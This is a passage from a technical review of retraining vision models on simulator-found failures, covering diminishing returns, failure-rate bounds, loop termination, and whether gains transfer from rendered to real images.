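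### Later rounds bring smaller gains

Returns also diminish in other retraining loops. *iTeach* (2024) fine-tuned a robot's object segmentation model on real scenes that it had handled badly, adding one scene per round. The model's score rose from 26.1 to 62.8 in the first round but reached only 76.6 after five. *RePair* (2026) retrained a model that matches images to captions. Retraining on newly mined failures raised the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct by 0.38 points in the first round and 0.09 in the second.

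Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent example in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They retrained driving planners on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. After each round, they measured how often the planner failed at each level of difficulty and generated more scenes at the levels where it failed most. They tested every round on the same 200 scenes, which they hadn't selected for failures, so the selection effect in the squeezeDet experiment doesn't arise.

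For one planner, ReCogDrive, the share of predictions without a collision on pedestrian scenes rose from 39.0% to 66.7% in the first round. After the next four rounds it was 70.8%, 75.1%, 74.6% and 76.5%. The group then trained the same planner on stop signs for four more rounds. Its share on the pedestrian scenes fell from 76.5% to 66.9% after two rounds and recovered to 73.3% by the end.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether repetition itself helps. After equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when they updated the failure rates every round, 72.3% when they kept using the first round's rates, and 69.1% when they ignored the rates and generated equal numbers of scenes at every level. Training on those evenly distributed scenes all at once gave 69.5%. The benefit therefore came from targeting the current failures, and splitting the same data into rounds added nothing. The gap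 between updated and fixed rates is less certain because 2.8 points is a small difference on 200 scenes.

A repeated loop can also raise its main score without making the model better. Luo and colleagues normally paired each training scene with a copy that had the pedestrian removed. When they left these copies out, the collision-free share rose to 94.4%, but mostly because the planner braked indiscriminately. On scenes without a pedestrian, it covered 22% of the distance an expert driver would, compared with 67% when training included the copies. Similarly, a detector could find every car by putting boxes everywhere.

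### Does a longer search mean a safer detector?

Dreossi and colleagues call the growing search time "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance". If every search tested scenes at the same speed and collected the same number of counterexamples, the increase from 6 to 26 hours means failures became 4.3 times rarer over two rounds.

The ordinary test set offers a way to check this. Any missed car makes an image a counterexample, so all the lost recall comes from failing images, and the failure rate $p$ is

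$$p = \frac{1 - \text{mean recall on all scenes}}{1 - \text{mean recall on failing scenes}}$$

This gives $0.0157/0.2018$, or 7.8%, for the original detector and $0.0058/0.2983$, or 1.9%, for the detector kept after the second round. Failures became about four times rarer, which agrees well with the search times.

The absolute rates are inconsistent. In the group's comparison of samplers, about 1% of uniform draws were counterexamples. The original detector's precision on the same test set implies a failure rate of at most 5%, below 7.8% but well above 1%. The trend is therefore more believable than any single rate.

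Search time also depends on things that have nothing to do with the detector's quality:

- **The sampler.** The error tables tripled the number of counterexamples per 10,000 iterations without any change to the detector, so they would have cut the search time to about a third.
- **The scene parameters.** A detector that handles all 36 car pictures might fail constantly on a 37th. Adding that picture to the generator would shorten the search immediately.
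- **The threshold.** At 0.8 instead of 0.75, an image with three correct boxes and one false one would fail, and the search would fill up sooner.

A faster computer also shortens the search, so a better measure than hours would be the number of random scenes per failure, with the generator and threshold held fixed.

A more thorough search can find many failures that even that number doesn't reflect. Madan and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on about half a million rendered pictures of objects. Starting from new pictures that it classified correctly, they searched nearby camera settings within the range used in training. For 71% of the pictures they found a setting that made the classifier fail, on average after changing the camera's position by only 1.8%. The classifier was already wrong on a quarter of ordinary renderings, so some nearby failures were to be expected. But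 their networks for classifying points were over 99% accurate on random tests, and the search could still make nearly all of them fail unless the training set was extremely large. Adding 20,000 of the failures to 100,000 training points made no difference in the case they tried.

### What a search without failures proves

Suppose a detector fails on a fraction $p$ of scenes and someone tests it on $n$ independent random scenes. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

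$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector has no failures on 300 test scenes, that supports a failure rate below 1%, and if it has none on 10,000, that supports a rate below 0.03%. Showing that it fails on fewer than one scene in a million takes about 3 million scenes, or about ten days at 0.3 seconds per scene, the speed implied by the group's figures for uniform sampling. The group doesn't report how many failures the fourth search had found when they stopped it after 50 hours, so that search doesn't give a bound on the failure rate.

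The bound holds only for the distribution that the scenes came from. If a kind of scene makes up a fraction $e$ of the draws, a test of $n$ scenes with no failures limits the failure rate within that kind to about $3/(ne)$. With 10,000 scenes, the limit is 3% for a kind that makes up 1% of draws and 30% for one that makes up 0.1%. The test gives no useful limit for much rarer kinds. The narrowest failure rule that Kim and colleagues found fits about one scene in 180,000. Even if a detector failed on every such scene, there would be a 95% chance that none appeared among 10,000 draws. If those scenes are more common on real roads than in the generator, the detector will also fail more often on real roads.

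Repeating the loop also makes it more likely that some search will find no failures by chance, which is a problem if the loop stops at the first such search. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), for example, declares success when its search finds no counterexample within a fixed number of iterations. If a detector's failure rate stays at 1% through every retraining, each search of 300 random scenes has a 5% chance of finding nothing, and the chance of at least one clean search in 20 rounds is 64%. The bound is valid only for a separate test on new scenes, run after the loop has ended and with its size fixed in advance.

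A controller can pass many random tests without being proven safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), a robot controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 random trials, which supports a failure rate below about 0.3%. A mathematical check of all its possible movements still couldn't certify it as safe, and found a possible violation after three time steps. Either the random trials missed a rare failure or the check was too cautious.

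### When must the loop end?

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when such a loop must end. They look for parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $J(\theta)$ while meeting a requirement $g(\theta, x) \ge 0$ for every allowed input $x$. As in program synthesis, the loop alternates between repair and search, but each search returns the input that violates the requirement most. The loop ends when no input violates the requirement, and the parameters then solve the whole problem.

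| Model | Allowed inputs | Search returns | Must the loop end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $g$ linear in $x$, such as linear regression with a linear requirement | A closed convex polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) | The worst violation | Yes |
| $g$ continuous and monotone in each variable separately, such as a single neuron | A box | The worst violation, at a corner if possible | Yes |
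| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst violation | Not always |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst violation | Unknown |
| Any model, even a linear one | Even a bounded interval | Any violation | Not always |

The proofs for the first two cases use the fact that the worst violation is always at a corner of the allowed region. The region has finitely many corners, and the loop is finished once it has met the requirement at all of them.

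Whether the loop ends can depend on which counterexample the search returns. For example, suppose a model outputs $\theta - x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and $\theta$ should be as close to 0 as possible, so the right answer is $\theta = 1$. If the search returns the worst violation, it returns $x = 1$, and the next repair sets $\theta$ to 1. If it may return any violation, it could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair raises $\theta$ only to the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ never reaches 1 and the loop never ends.

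This worst case may be uncommon in practice. When Boetius and colleagues repaired small networks for tasks such as aircraft control and digit recognition, searches that stopped at the first violation usually led to a repair. On the larger of these networks, such searches often made the whole repair faster, because finding the worst violation took so long. But a year later, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) noted that the loop still had no general guarantee of ending.

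A rendered-image detector satisfies one of the conditions, since its scene parameters have bounded ranges. It fails most of the others:

- Retraining can leave old counterexamples unfixed.
- Random sampling returns any failure it comes across, not the worst one, and can't prove that none are left.
- Accuracy isn't linear or monotone in the scene parameters. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars at middle distance, so moving a car steadily away could make the detector fail and then succeed again.
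- Precision and recall jump from one value to another instead of varying continuously, and car models and backgrounds are categories.

Kresse and colleagues can guarantee that their repair procedure ends because they change controllers directly instead of retraining them. Their controllers divide all possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. A repair changes the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. They prove that the procedure ends if the numbers of available actions and time steps are also finite, and if the solver that combines the repairs always finds a solution when there is one. It then returns either a certified controller or "unknown".

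A detector can't easily use such patches. The controller measures its own state, which identifies the cell it is in. A detector receives only the image, so it would first have to determine from the pixels that the scene contains, say, a partly hidden car on a forest road.

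## What happens to accuracy on real images?

The Berkeley experiments can't show whether retraining on failing scenes helps a detector on real camera images, because Dreossi and colleagues tested on images made by pasting in pictures of cars, and Fremont and colleagues tested on images from GTA-V. The 2018 paper suggests extending the method to real roads with domain adaptation or transfer learning, which adjust a network to a new kind of image. Other groups have since tested similar repairs on real images, though most of their networks don't draw boxes around objects.

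Overall accuracy on a real test set can hide both a good repair and the damage it does. If the failure class makes up a fraction $e$ of the test images, the overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = e\,\Delta_{\text{failing}} + (1-e)\,\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If the targeted class makes up 1% of the images and retraining raises accuracy on it by 40 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by only 0.4 points, and a loss of about 0.4 points on the other images cancels the gain. A convincing test therefore measures accuracy on failing and ordinary scenes separately. It also needs the control that the 2018 experiments lacked, a network retrained on the same number of untargeted synthetic images.

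### Translating simulated scenes into realistic pictures

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents DESIGNATE, the method most similar to the Berkeley loop among those tested on real images. Its network does semantic segmentation, so it gives every pixel a class, such as road or car, and draws no boxes. It doesn't separate one car from another, so it can't report one car as three, and two touching cars can correctly come out as a single patch of car pixels. The network's score is the IoU of the car pixels, which is the number of pixels that are car in both the output and the true labels, divided by the number that are car in either. A nearby car counts for much more in this score than a distant one because it covers many more pixels.

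The search works as follows:

1. Choose a position and direction for the camera car in AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft.
2. Take AirSim's label map of the view, in which each colour stands for one class.
3. Turn the label map into a street picture with Pix2PixHD, an image generator that learned from the photographs and label maps in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 mostly German cities.
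4. Run the segmentation network on the picture and compute the IoU for cars.
5. Measure how much the picture differs from the most similar one already kept.
6. Create the next scenes by recombining and changing those with a low IoU and a large difference.

The training images take their scene layout from AirSim and their textures and lighting from the generator, so the training set contains none of AirSim's own renders.

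The program measures the difference between two pictures by running both through ResNet50, an image classifier, and taking the distance between the features the classifier computes. Comparing pixels would work badly because turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel, so two views of the same situation would count as completely different.

The translation can make the labels wrong. If the generator leaves out a car that is in the label map, the network's score drops even though it correctly detects no car. Attaoui and colleagues therefore also run the network on AirSim's rendering, and discard the scene if the IoU on the rendering is more than 0.1 higher than on the translated picture. For example, they discard a scene with an IoU of 0.7 on the rendering and 0.2 on the translation, on the assumption that the generator left out a car. But the network may have missed a car that is clearly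 visible in the translation, so the filter probably removes some genuine failures too. They also reject scenes without cars, scenes in which cars cover 40% of the picture or more, and camera positions off the road.

Each search tried 1,200 scenes and kept 721 on average. In at least a quarter of the kept pictures, the network didn't label a single car pixel correctly.

### Results on real streets

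Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 pictures from one search to the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and trained the network for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They did this ten times for each method. They tested on the 500 Cityscapes validation images because the official test set has no public labels. Nobody had chosen those photographs because a network failed on them, so the results avoid the selection effect in the squeezeDet experiments.

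Two earlier test generators served as comparisons. DeepJanus searches for pairs of nearly identical scenes where the network gets one right and the other wrong. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs. The table also includes a second experiment, on images of Mars, scored by mean IoU over all terrain types.

| Added to the training data | Streets, median | Streets, mean | Mars, median | Mars, mean |
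| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original network) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Nothing, but trained for longer | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DESIGNATE, searching only for low IoU | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DESIGNATE, comparing pixels instead of features | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
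| DESIGNATE, without translation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepJanus, without translation | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| TACTIC | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |

Retraining with DESIGNATE raised median accuracy on real images from 0.82 to 0.90, which is the paper's headline gain of eight percentage points. Longer training alone raised the median by two points, and adding random translated scenes raised it by three. Mean accuracy rose eleven points with DESIGNATE and three with each of the other two methods. The search therefore contributed most of the improvement, even though its training sets had fewer added images than the random ones.

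Scores rose most on the hardest photographs. The 25th-percentile score rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the 5th-percentile score rose from 0 to 0.34. With every other method, the 5th-percentile score stayed at 0. Attaoui and colleagues didn't sort the photographs by type of scene, so we can't tell whether the network improved on the situations that the search had found.

Variety among the added images seems to have mattered more than how badly the network failed on them. The search that aimed only for a low IoU found the worst failures, with a median IoU of 0.67 compared with 0.77 for the full method, but its images were less useful for training. Ranking the eight sets of added images by variety gives almost the same order as ranking them by mean score after retraining. DESIGNATE comes first in both rankings, and random scenes and TACTIC come last. This fits the squeezeDet result for cross-entropy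 sampling, which produced counterexamples that resembled one another and did little for recall.

The evidence that translation helps is mixed. Without it, the mean score after retraining was six points lower for DESIGNATE but one point higher for DeepJanus. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that simulator images are less effective than realistic ones for retraining, but the street results support this for only one of the two search methods.

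TACTIC's poor result is weak evidence about whether changing the weather in images helps. Its pictures of rain and daytime snow showed no visible cars, so their labels were wrong. It did no better than longer training, even though it made its pictures from 220 of the validation photographs and so trained the network on altered copies of its own test images.

The size of DESIGNATE's advantage is also somewhat uncertain. The published spreads and significance tests use images as data points, not the ten retrained networks. An image score drawn at random from the DESIGNATE networks is higher than one from the networks retrained on random scenes about 61% of the time, a small effect on the paper's own scale. Two of the medians differ by up to 0.02 between the paper's text and its table. For the street scenes, Attaoui and colleagues report scores only for cars, so retraining could have made the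 network worse at pedestrians or road edges. The generator was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test photographs, so the result may not carry over to other cameras and cities.

### Results on Mars

Attaoui and colleagues built a cruder simulator with Unreal Engine, a game engine, to test a network that labels rock, bedrock, sand and soil for a Mars rover. They added at most 900 simulated images to 16,064 real training images and tested on 966 other real images.

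Retraining with DESIGNATE raised the median score by nine points but the mean by only four, partly because the highest scores fell. The 75th percentile dropped from 0.77 to 0.69. The added images probably didn't cause this drop, because training longer on the original images lowered the 75th percentile further, to 0.63. The mean was two points higher with DESIGNATE than with random translated scenes.

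Untranslated pictures from the same search lowered the mean from 0.49 to 0.47, even though they were the most varied set in the Mars experiment. Varied pictures aren't necessarily useful for training if they look too different from the real ones.

### Starting from failures on real images

A search that starts in a simulator may find failures that rarely occur in real images. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) instead start with real images that a network got wrong. They worked with IEE Sensing, which develops sensors for car interiors, on two networks that are not object detectors. One sorts pictures of a head into nine poses, and the other marks 27 points on a face.

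The SEDE method first groups the failing photographs. A program estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output for each photograph, then clusters photographs with similar patterns. Photographs in a cluster presumably share a cause of failure, such as a head turned far to one side. A genetic search then adjusts a face simulator until it renders varied faces with the same pattern. Further searches collect faces on which the network fails and very similar ones that it handles correctly. A rule learner compares the two sets and returns ranges of scene parameters, such as a head turned by more than 50 degrees in poor light.

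The simulator could reproduce most of the real failures, and SEDE found rules for 26 of the 31 clusters. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that jewellery, which their simulator can't render, caused the failures in one of the other five. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network did significantly worse on new images that fit the rule than on random ones. In the more detailed of two simulators, its accuracy was between 34% and 67% on images that fit a rule, and 85% on random images.

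Kim and colleagues had suggested retraining on images from such rules, and Fahmy and colleagues did it. They rendered 50 images per cluster and continued training the existing network on these, all the real training photographs and 5% of the earlier simulator images. They compared SEDE with two baselines that added equally many rendered images. One used random images. The other, HUDD, chose from random images those with neuron patterns closest to the clusters. The table gives accuracy on real photographs, averaged over ten repeats:

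| Task | Before (%) | Random images (%) | HUDD (%) | SEDE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face points | 80.1 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 56.2 |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 69.7 |

Retraining with SEDE's images gave accuracy 9 to 14 points higher than retraining with random images. In two of the three cases, the network retrained with random images was less accurate than before. The added images may not be the cause, because every retraining also dropped 95% of the earlier simulator images, keeping only 150 of 3,000 for the face points.

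The gains would probably be smaller on new photographs. Fahmy and colleagues took the failing photographs from the test set and then measured accuracy on the same set, so SEDE generated training images to match known test failures. In each repeat, they also trained three networks and kept the one with the best test accuracy. HUDD had both advantages too, so comparing SEDE with HUDD is fairer, and SEDE was still 6 to 10 points better. But the head-pose test set has 500 pictures of one person, and the training photographs show only one other person.

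Accuracy here covers the whole test set, including photographs the network had already handled correctly, so the gains outweighed any new mistakes. Fahmy and colleagues don't report how many photographs in each failing cluster the retrained network got right, so it could still fail on some clusters even though its overall accuracy rose.

### A detector and vehicles seen from new angles

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) tested the YOLOv8 object detector on real night-time infrared images of eight vehicle types, from pickup trucks to tanks, at distances of one to two kilometres. They split the images by vehicle orientation, so that every test image showed a vehicle at an angle at least 50 degrees from any in the real training data. They then rendered vehicles at the missing angles in the Unity game engine and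 added 9,000 of these images to 9,000 real ones.

Adding rendered vehicles at angles missing from the real training data raised mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 90.0% to 94.6%. The group chose the angles to fill a known gap in the data, without searching for scenes that made the detector fail. A larger dataset doesn't explain the gain, because with the total held at 9,000 images, an even mix of real and rendered images did best. A mix of about 5% real and 95% rendered images did roughly as well as 9,000 real ones. The group didn't test rendered vehicles at angles the real data already covered, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new angles and how much from rendered vehicles in general.

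Mital and colleagues then used the detector's remaining mistakes to change the 3D models. They looked for the parts of an image that led the detector to a class, using a method called SHAP. It hides random parts of the image a thousand times and records how the class score changes. When the detector confused two vehicles, a person compared the important parts and made one of two kinds of change:

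- **More realistic.** The detector took some SUVs for a BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, because the SUV's hot bonnet looked like the carrier's exhaust. The group made the rendered SUV's body less shiny, which brought its rear and sides closer to the real ones and gave the detector something better to go by. These confusions fell from 57 to 24.
- **Less realistic.** The detector also confused the hot engine of the ZSU23, an anti-aircraft vehicle, with the same exhaust. The group made the rendered engine much darker than a real one, so that the detector would rely on it less.

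The same changes also helped two larger versions of YOLOv8, although the group had designed them around the mistakes of the smallest:

| Training data | mAP, smallest version (%) | mAP, small version (%) | mAP, largest version (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real images only | 90.0 | – | – |
| Plus initial rendered images | 94.6 | 95.6 | 89.6 |
| With the more realistic SUV | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
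| With the less realistic ZSU23 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| With both | 96.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |

Here the initial rendered images serve as the untargeted control, so the further 1.5-point gain for the smallest version comes from the changes to the models. Two training methods that give more weight to difficult examples reached only 94.4% and 94.5% on the initial images. This agrees with the earlier evidence that new data can produce gains that reweighting existing data can't.

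The group probably measured the 1.5 points on the same images that had guided the changes, because it examined confusions at angles such as 70 to 75 degrees, and only the test data had real frames from those angles. It reports no results for the angles in the real training set, so this experiment can't show whether accuracy on ordinary views rose or fell.

### Rare animals and the cost to common ones

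Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured both sides of that trade-off in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*. They worked with camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Only 44 of the 13,553 training images showed deer, so they rendered deer in simulated forests. Their network classifies animals already cropped from photographs, so it doesn't have to find them. They tested it on real photographs, some from cameras in the training data and some from new locations.

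| Rendered deer added | Error on deer at new cameras | Average error on other animals at new cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 28% lower | Less than 0.5% higher |
| 100,000 | 39% lower | Less than 0.5% higher |
| 1.4 million | 88% lower | 13% higher |

A few rendered images produced most of the improvement, since increasing their number from 120 to 100,000 improved the result only from 28% to 39%. With 1.4 million, 99% of the training images showed deer, and the network began to misclassify other animals as deer. Its recall for deer rose while its precision fell, so part of the large reduction in error came from labeling more animals as deer.

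Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a repair. In another test, Beery and colleagues reduced the deer error to 36%, which they describe as a 54% decrease, so the original error must have been about 78%. A 39% reduction from that level is about 30 percentage points. But if deer make up 0.3% of images in use, as they do in the training data, those 30 points add only 0.1 points to overall accuracy. The error on other animals varied by 0.2 points between identical training runs, which is enough to hide the entire improvement.

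Retraining also made the network worse at recognizing deer in images from the cameras in its training data. Animals at one location tend to follow the same routes, so almost every deer in the test images from those cameras looked like one of the 44 in training, and the original network could do well by memorizing those 44. Rendered deer forced it to learn more general features of deer. An engineer who tested only at familiar locations would have concluded that the synthetic images reduced accuracy.

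Beery and colleagues tested whether frequency alone explains the gain, though they didn't add rendered images of other animals as an untargeted control. Repeating the 44 real deer as often as the rendered ones gave worse results than leaving the training set unbalanced, because the network overfitted to those few animals. Cutting the 44 deer out and pasting them onto empty camera-trap photographs worked much better, almost as well as the best simulator. Using half pasted and half rendered deer gave the 36% error, while the error on other animals rose by less than 2%. Some of the empty backgrounds came from the test locations, which gave the pasted images an advantage.

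The appearance of the rendered deer mattered as well as their number. Varying the pose, the lighting and the deer model together worked better than varying any one of them, and adding night scenes had the largest effect. About half of the real deer pictures were taken at night, so training only on daytime renderings would have taught the network to expect deer by day. The same mistake is easy to make when retraining on failing scenes. If a search finds overlapping cars mainly at noon, the new training images will also link overlap with noon.

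Two follow-up papers on camera-trap deer tried to reduce the effect of differences between rendered and real animals. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) made the colours of the rendered deer more like those in the photographs. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021) instead trained the network to treat real and rendered deer more alike, which significantly improved accuracy on deer without a notable loss on other animals.

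*Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) proposed placing rendered cars in real photographs of street scenes. This adds rare poses and models, and lets the same real car appear many times with different parts hidden. It would be a natural way to repeat the overlapping-car experiment with real backgrounds.

### How much do untargeted images help a detector?

Targeting a detector's failures matters little if almost any rendered image would improve its accuracy on real photographs. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) provides a baseline because its rendered images were not chosen for being difficult. Hutter-Mironovova trained YOLOv8 to detect seven kinds of fruit, using 50 or 100 photographs of plastic fruit and up to 5,000 rendered images with random lighting, positions and overlaps. The two test sets each had 100 photographs, one with the same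 plastic fruit and background as in training and one with real fruit on a new background.

| Training photographs | Rendered images | mAP, plastic fruit | mAP, real fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.984 | 0.680 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.565 |
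| 0 | 5,000 | 0.656 | 0.510 |

Adding rendered images to photographs made almost no difference to accuracy on plastic fruit. On real fruit, it raised mAP by 4.0 points in one case out of four and lowered it by 0.1 to 2.3 points in the others. The one gain is doubtful, because going from 50 to 100 photographs without any rendered images lowered mAP on real fruit by 4.5 points. Differences of this size may be due to chance or to overfitting on plastic fruit. Hutter-Mironovova concludes that mixed training makes the detector more robust, but the results clearly support this only in comparison with training on rendered images alone. Replacing YOLOv8 with a newer detector, YOLO26, raised mAP on real fruit from 0.748 to 0.804 with the same 50 photographs, a larger gain than any set of rendered images gave.

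Targeting a detector's weaknesses can also lead to lower accuracy on real images than random selection does, as it did when Félix and colleagues redrew objects from classes on which the detector did poorly. DESIGNATE and SEDE did get better results than retraining on random images, but both targeted much more specific situations than a whole class, and neither trained a network to predict bounding boxes.

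## Does the detector learn one simulator's rendering artifacts?

Retraining can fit a detector to one simulator's rendering in two ways. The search may collect scenes that the detector gets wrong only because of a fault in the simulator, and training on the added scenes may teach the detector to recognize a kind of object by the way the simulator draws it. The Berkeley experiments with GTA-V can't show how often either happens, because their training and test images all come from the same game. Evidence from other systems suggests that both risks are real. Many failures found in one simulator don't recur in another, and detectors trained only on rendered images can miss far more objects in camera images.

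### Faults that a search finds

A search looks for low scores, which a simulator's mistakes can cause as easily as a detector's. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, for example, GTA-V added pedestrians that they hadn't requested. The labels on those images were still correct for a car detector, since a pedestrian isn't a car, and training on them might even have reduced the false boxes. But the game supplied no data on these pedestrians, so the images would have no boxes for them, and training a detector that also looks for people would teach it to ignore people close to the camera. Kim and colleagues planned to move to simulators that allow deterministic control, such as CARLA.

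Some of Fremont and colleagues' scenes placed cars on pavements or central reservations because their map of the roads had errors. GTA-V doesn't provide a usable map, so they made one from a schematic bird's-eye picture of the game world. Their program turned the picture black and white, found the kerbs by edge detection, and assumed that traffic flows at right angles to the shortest line across the road. By default, Scenic rejects scenes in which objects collide, lie outside the permitted area or can't be seen from the camera, but a car on a pavement that the map marks as road passes all three checks. The group removed those images by hand.

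A search concentrates such faults, just as it concentrates wrong labels. If 1% of scenes have a misplaced car and the detector fails on them 20 times as often as on other scenes, about 17% of the counterexamples contain a misplaced car.

Some failures don't recur even in the same simulator. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the SVL simulator and found that many failures were not completely reproducible with identical settings. The main cause was Apollo's nondeterministic behavior, though the simulator also became slower and less responsive over many tests. Rendering each failing scene again before adding it to the training data would catch many failures that don't recur.

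The description of a failure can also depend on details specific to one simulator. The traffic-island rule found by Kim and colleagues names a car model and a map coordinate that exist only in the game. A matching rule for successes required the map coordinate *x* to be at least −198.1. Kim and colleagues worked out that, from the camera's fixed position, this meant the car was more than about 11 metres away. The rule can be tested in another simulator once it is stated as a distance instead of a map coordinate.

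### Overlap and the rendered look

Targeted training data can mislead a detector even if the simulator works perfectly. Suppose a training set has 5,000 camera images, 50 of which show one car partly hiding another, and an engineer adds 500 rendered scenes of overlapping cars. Rendered images then make up 500 of the 550 examples of overlap (91%), and every rendered image shows an overlap. Anything that marks an image as rendered, such as the absence of camera noise, therefore predicts a partly hidden car.

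The effect is easiest to see in terms of odds. Suppose the detector picks up some evidence of a hidden car, such as part of a second roof, that is 20 times as likely if there is a hidden car as if there isn't. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden car} \mid \text{evidence, look})}{P(\text{no hidden car} \mid \text{evidence, look})} = 20 \times \frac{P(\text{hidden car} \mid \text{look})}{P(\text{no hidden car} \mid \text{look})}$$

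About 1% of camera images contain an overlap, so the evidence raises the probability of a hidden car to only 17%. In the rendered images that probability is already 100% before the detector examines the cars, so it can find the hidden cars in the simulator and still miss them in camera images.

Adding rendered scenes without overlap weakens this link:

| Ordinary rendered scenes added | Rendered images with overlap | Probability of a hidden car, rendered image | Probability of a hidden car, camera image |
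| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| 500 | 50% | 95% | 17% |
| 4,500 | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| 49,500 | 1% | 17% | 17% |

The last column doesn't change, so ordinary scenes don't repair anything by themselves. They help because the detector can no longer use the rendered look to predict a hidden car, so it has to get better at recognizing hidden cars to do well on the rendered images. If it learns to use evidence that is 500 times as likely with a hidden car as without one, the probability on a camera image rises to 83%.

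But the better evidence may itself be a rendering artifact. For instance, the edge where one car covers another might be unnaturally sharp in the simulator. Ordinary rendered scenes with no overlap don't discourage a detector from relying on that edge, because the edge does indicate an overlap in every rendered image. Only the 50 camera images could correct this, and their share of the training set falls from 1% to 0.91% even if the engineer adds no ordinary scenes.

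*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) analyses the same problem for image classifiers. In its example, most photographs of landbirds show them on land and most photographs of waterbirds show them on water. Adding generated landbirds on water and waterbirds on land balances the totals. But most generated pictures with water show landbirds, while most photographs with water still show waterbirds. A network that can tell generated pictures from photographs can learn a separate rule for each.

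They prove that adding synthetic images cannot remove every such link. If $Y$ is the class, $B$ the background and $G$ whether an image is real or synthetic, then $P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$ for every way of adding synthetic images to a biased dataset. Added images don't change the real ones, so the background still predicts the class among the real images. For example, suppose all the photographs of overlapping cars were taken in cities. If we add rendered images of overlapping cars on country roads, the photographs of country roads still contain no overlaps, and a detector could still predict none in such photographs.

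The two-car experiment by Fremont and colleagues is some evidence against the crudest version of the shortcut. As the share of overlap scenes in training rose to 30%, precision on ordinary scenes stayed at about 96%, so the detector hadn't begun to report extra cars everywhere. But because all the images were rendered, the detector couldn't have used the rendered look to tell overlap scenes from ordinary ones. Every scene also had exactly two cars, so a detector that had learned to report two cars every time would have passed the same test.

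### How to detect the problem

Different tests rule out different explanations for an improvement:

| What the detector has learned | New 3D models, same simulator | Same 3D models, second simulator | Matched camera images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To recognize particular 3D models | No improvement | Improvement | No improvement |
| To use one simulator's artifacts | Improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
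| To recognize partly hidden cars | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

Real results will fall between these extremes. The test on new 3D models can't expose a reliance on artifacts because the same program renders the new models. Image classifiers have passed this test in one experiment and failed it in another.

The engineer has to test both the original and the retrained detector in the second simulator, since one program's scenes may be harder than the other's. If retraining raises recall on overlapping cars from 82% to 90% in the first simulator and from 75% to 77% in the second, a quarter of the gain has carried over. The second simulator may share some artifacts with the first, such as missing sensor noise, so success there is weaker evidence than success on camera images.

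Matched camera images are photographs that differ as little as possible except in the feature of interest, such as two photographs of the same street, one with the second car hidden and one with it in plain view. In unmatched photographs, hidden cars could appear mostly on busy streets, which would make it hard to tell which of the two affected the detector.

A simpler test uses no simulator other than the original. The engineer renders scenes with a single car and counts how often the detector reports a second car behind it, before and after retraining. If retraining makes these false detections more common in rendered scenes but not in similar photographs, the detector has probably learned to associate the simulator's rendering style with overlapping cars.

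### Do failures recur in a second simulator?

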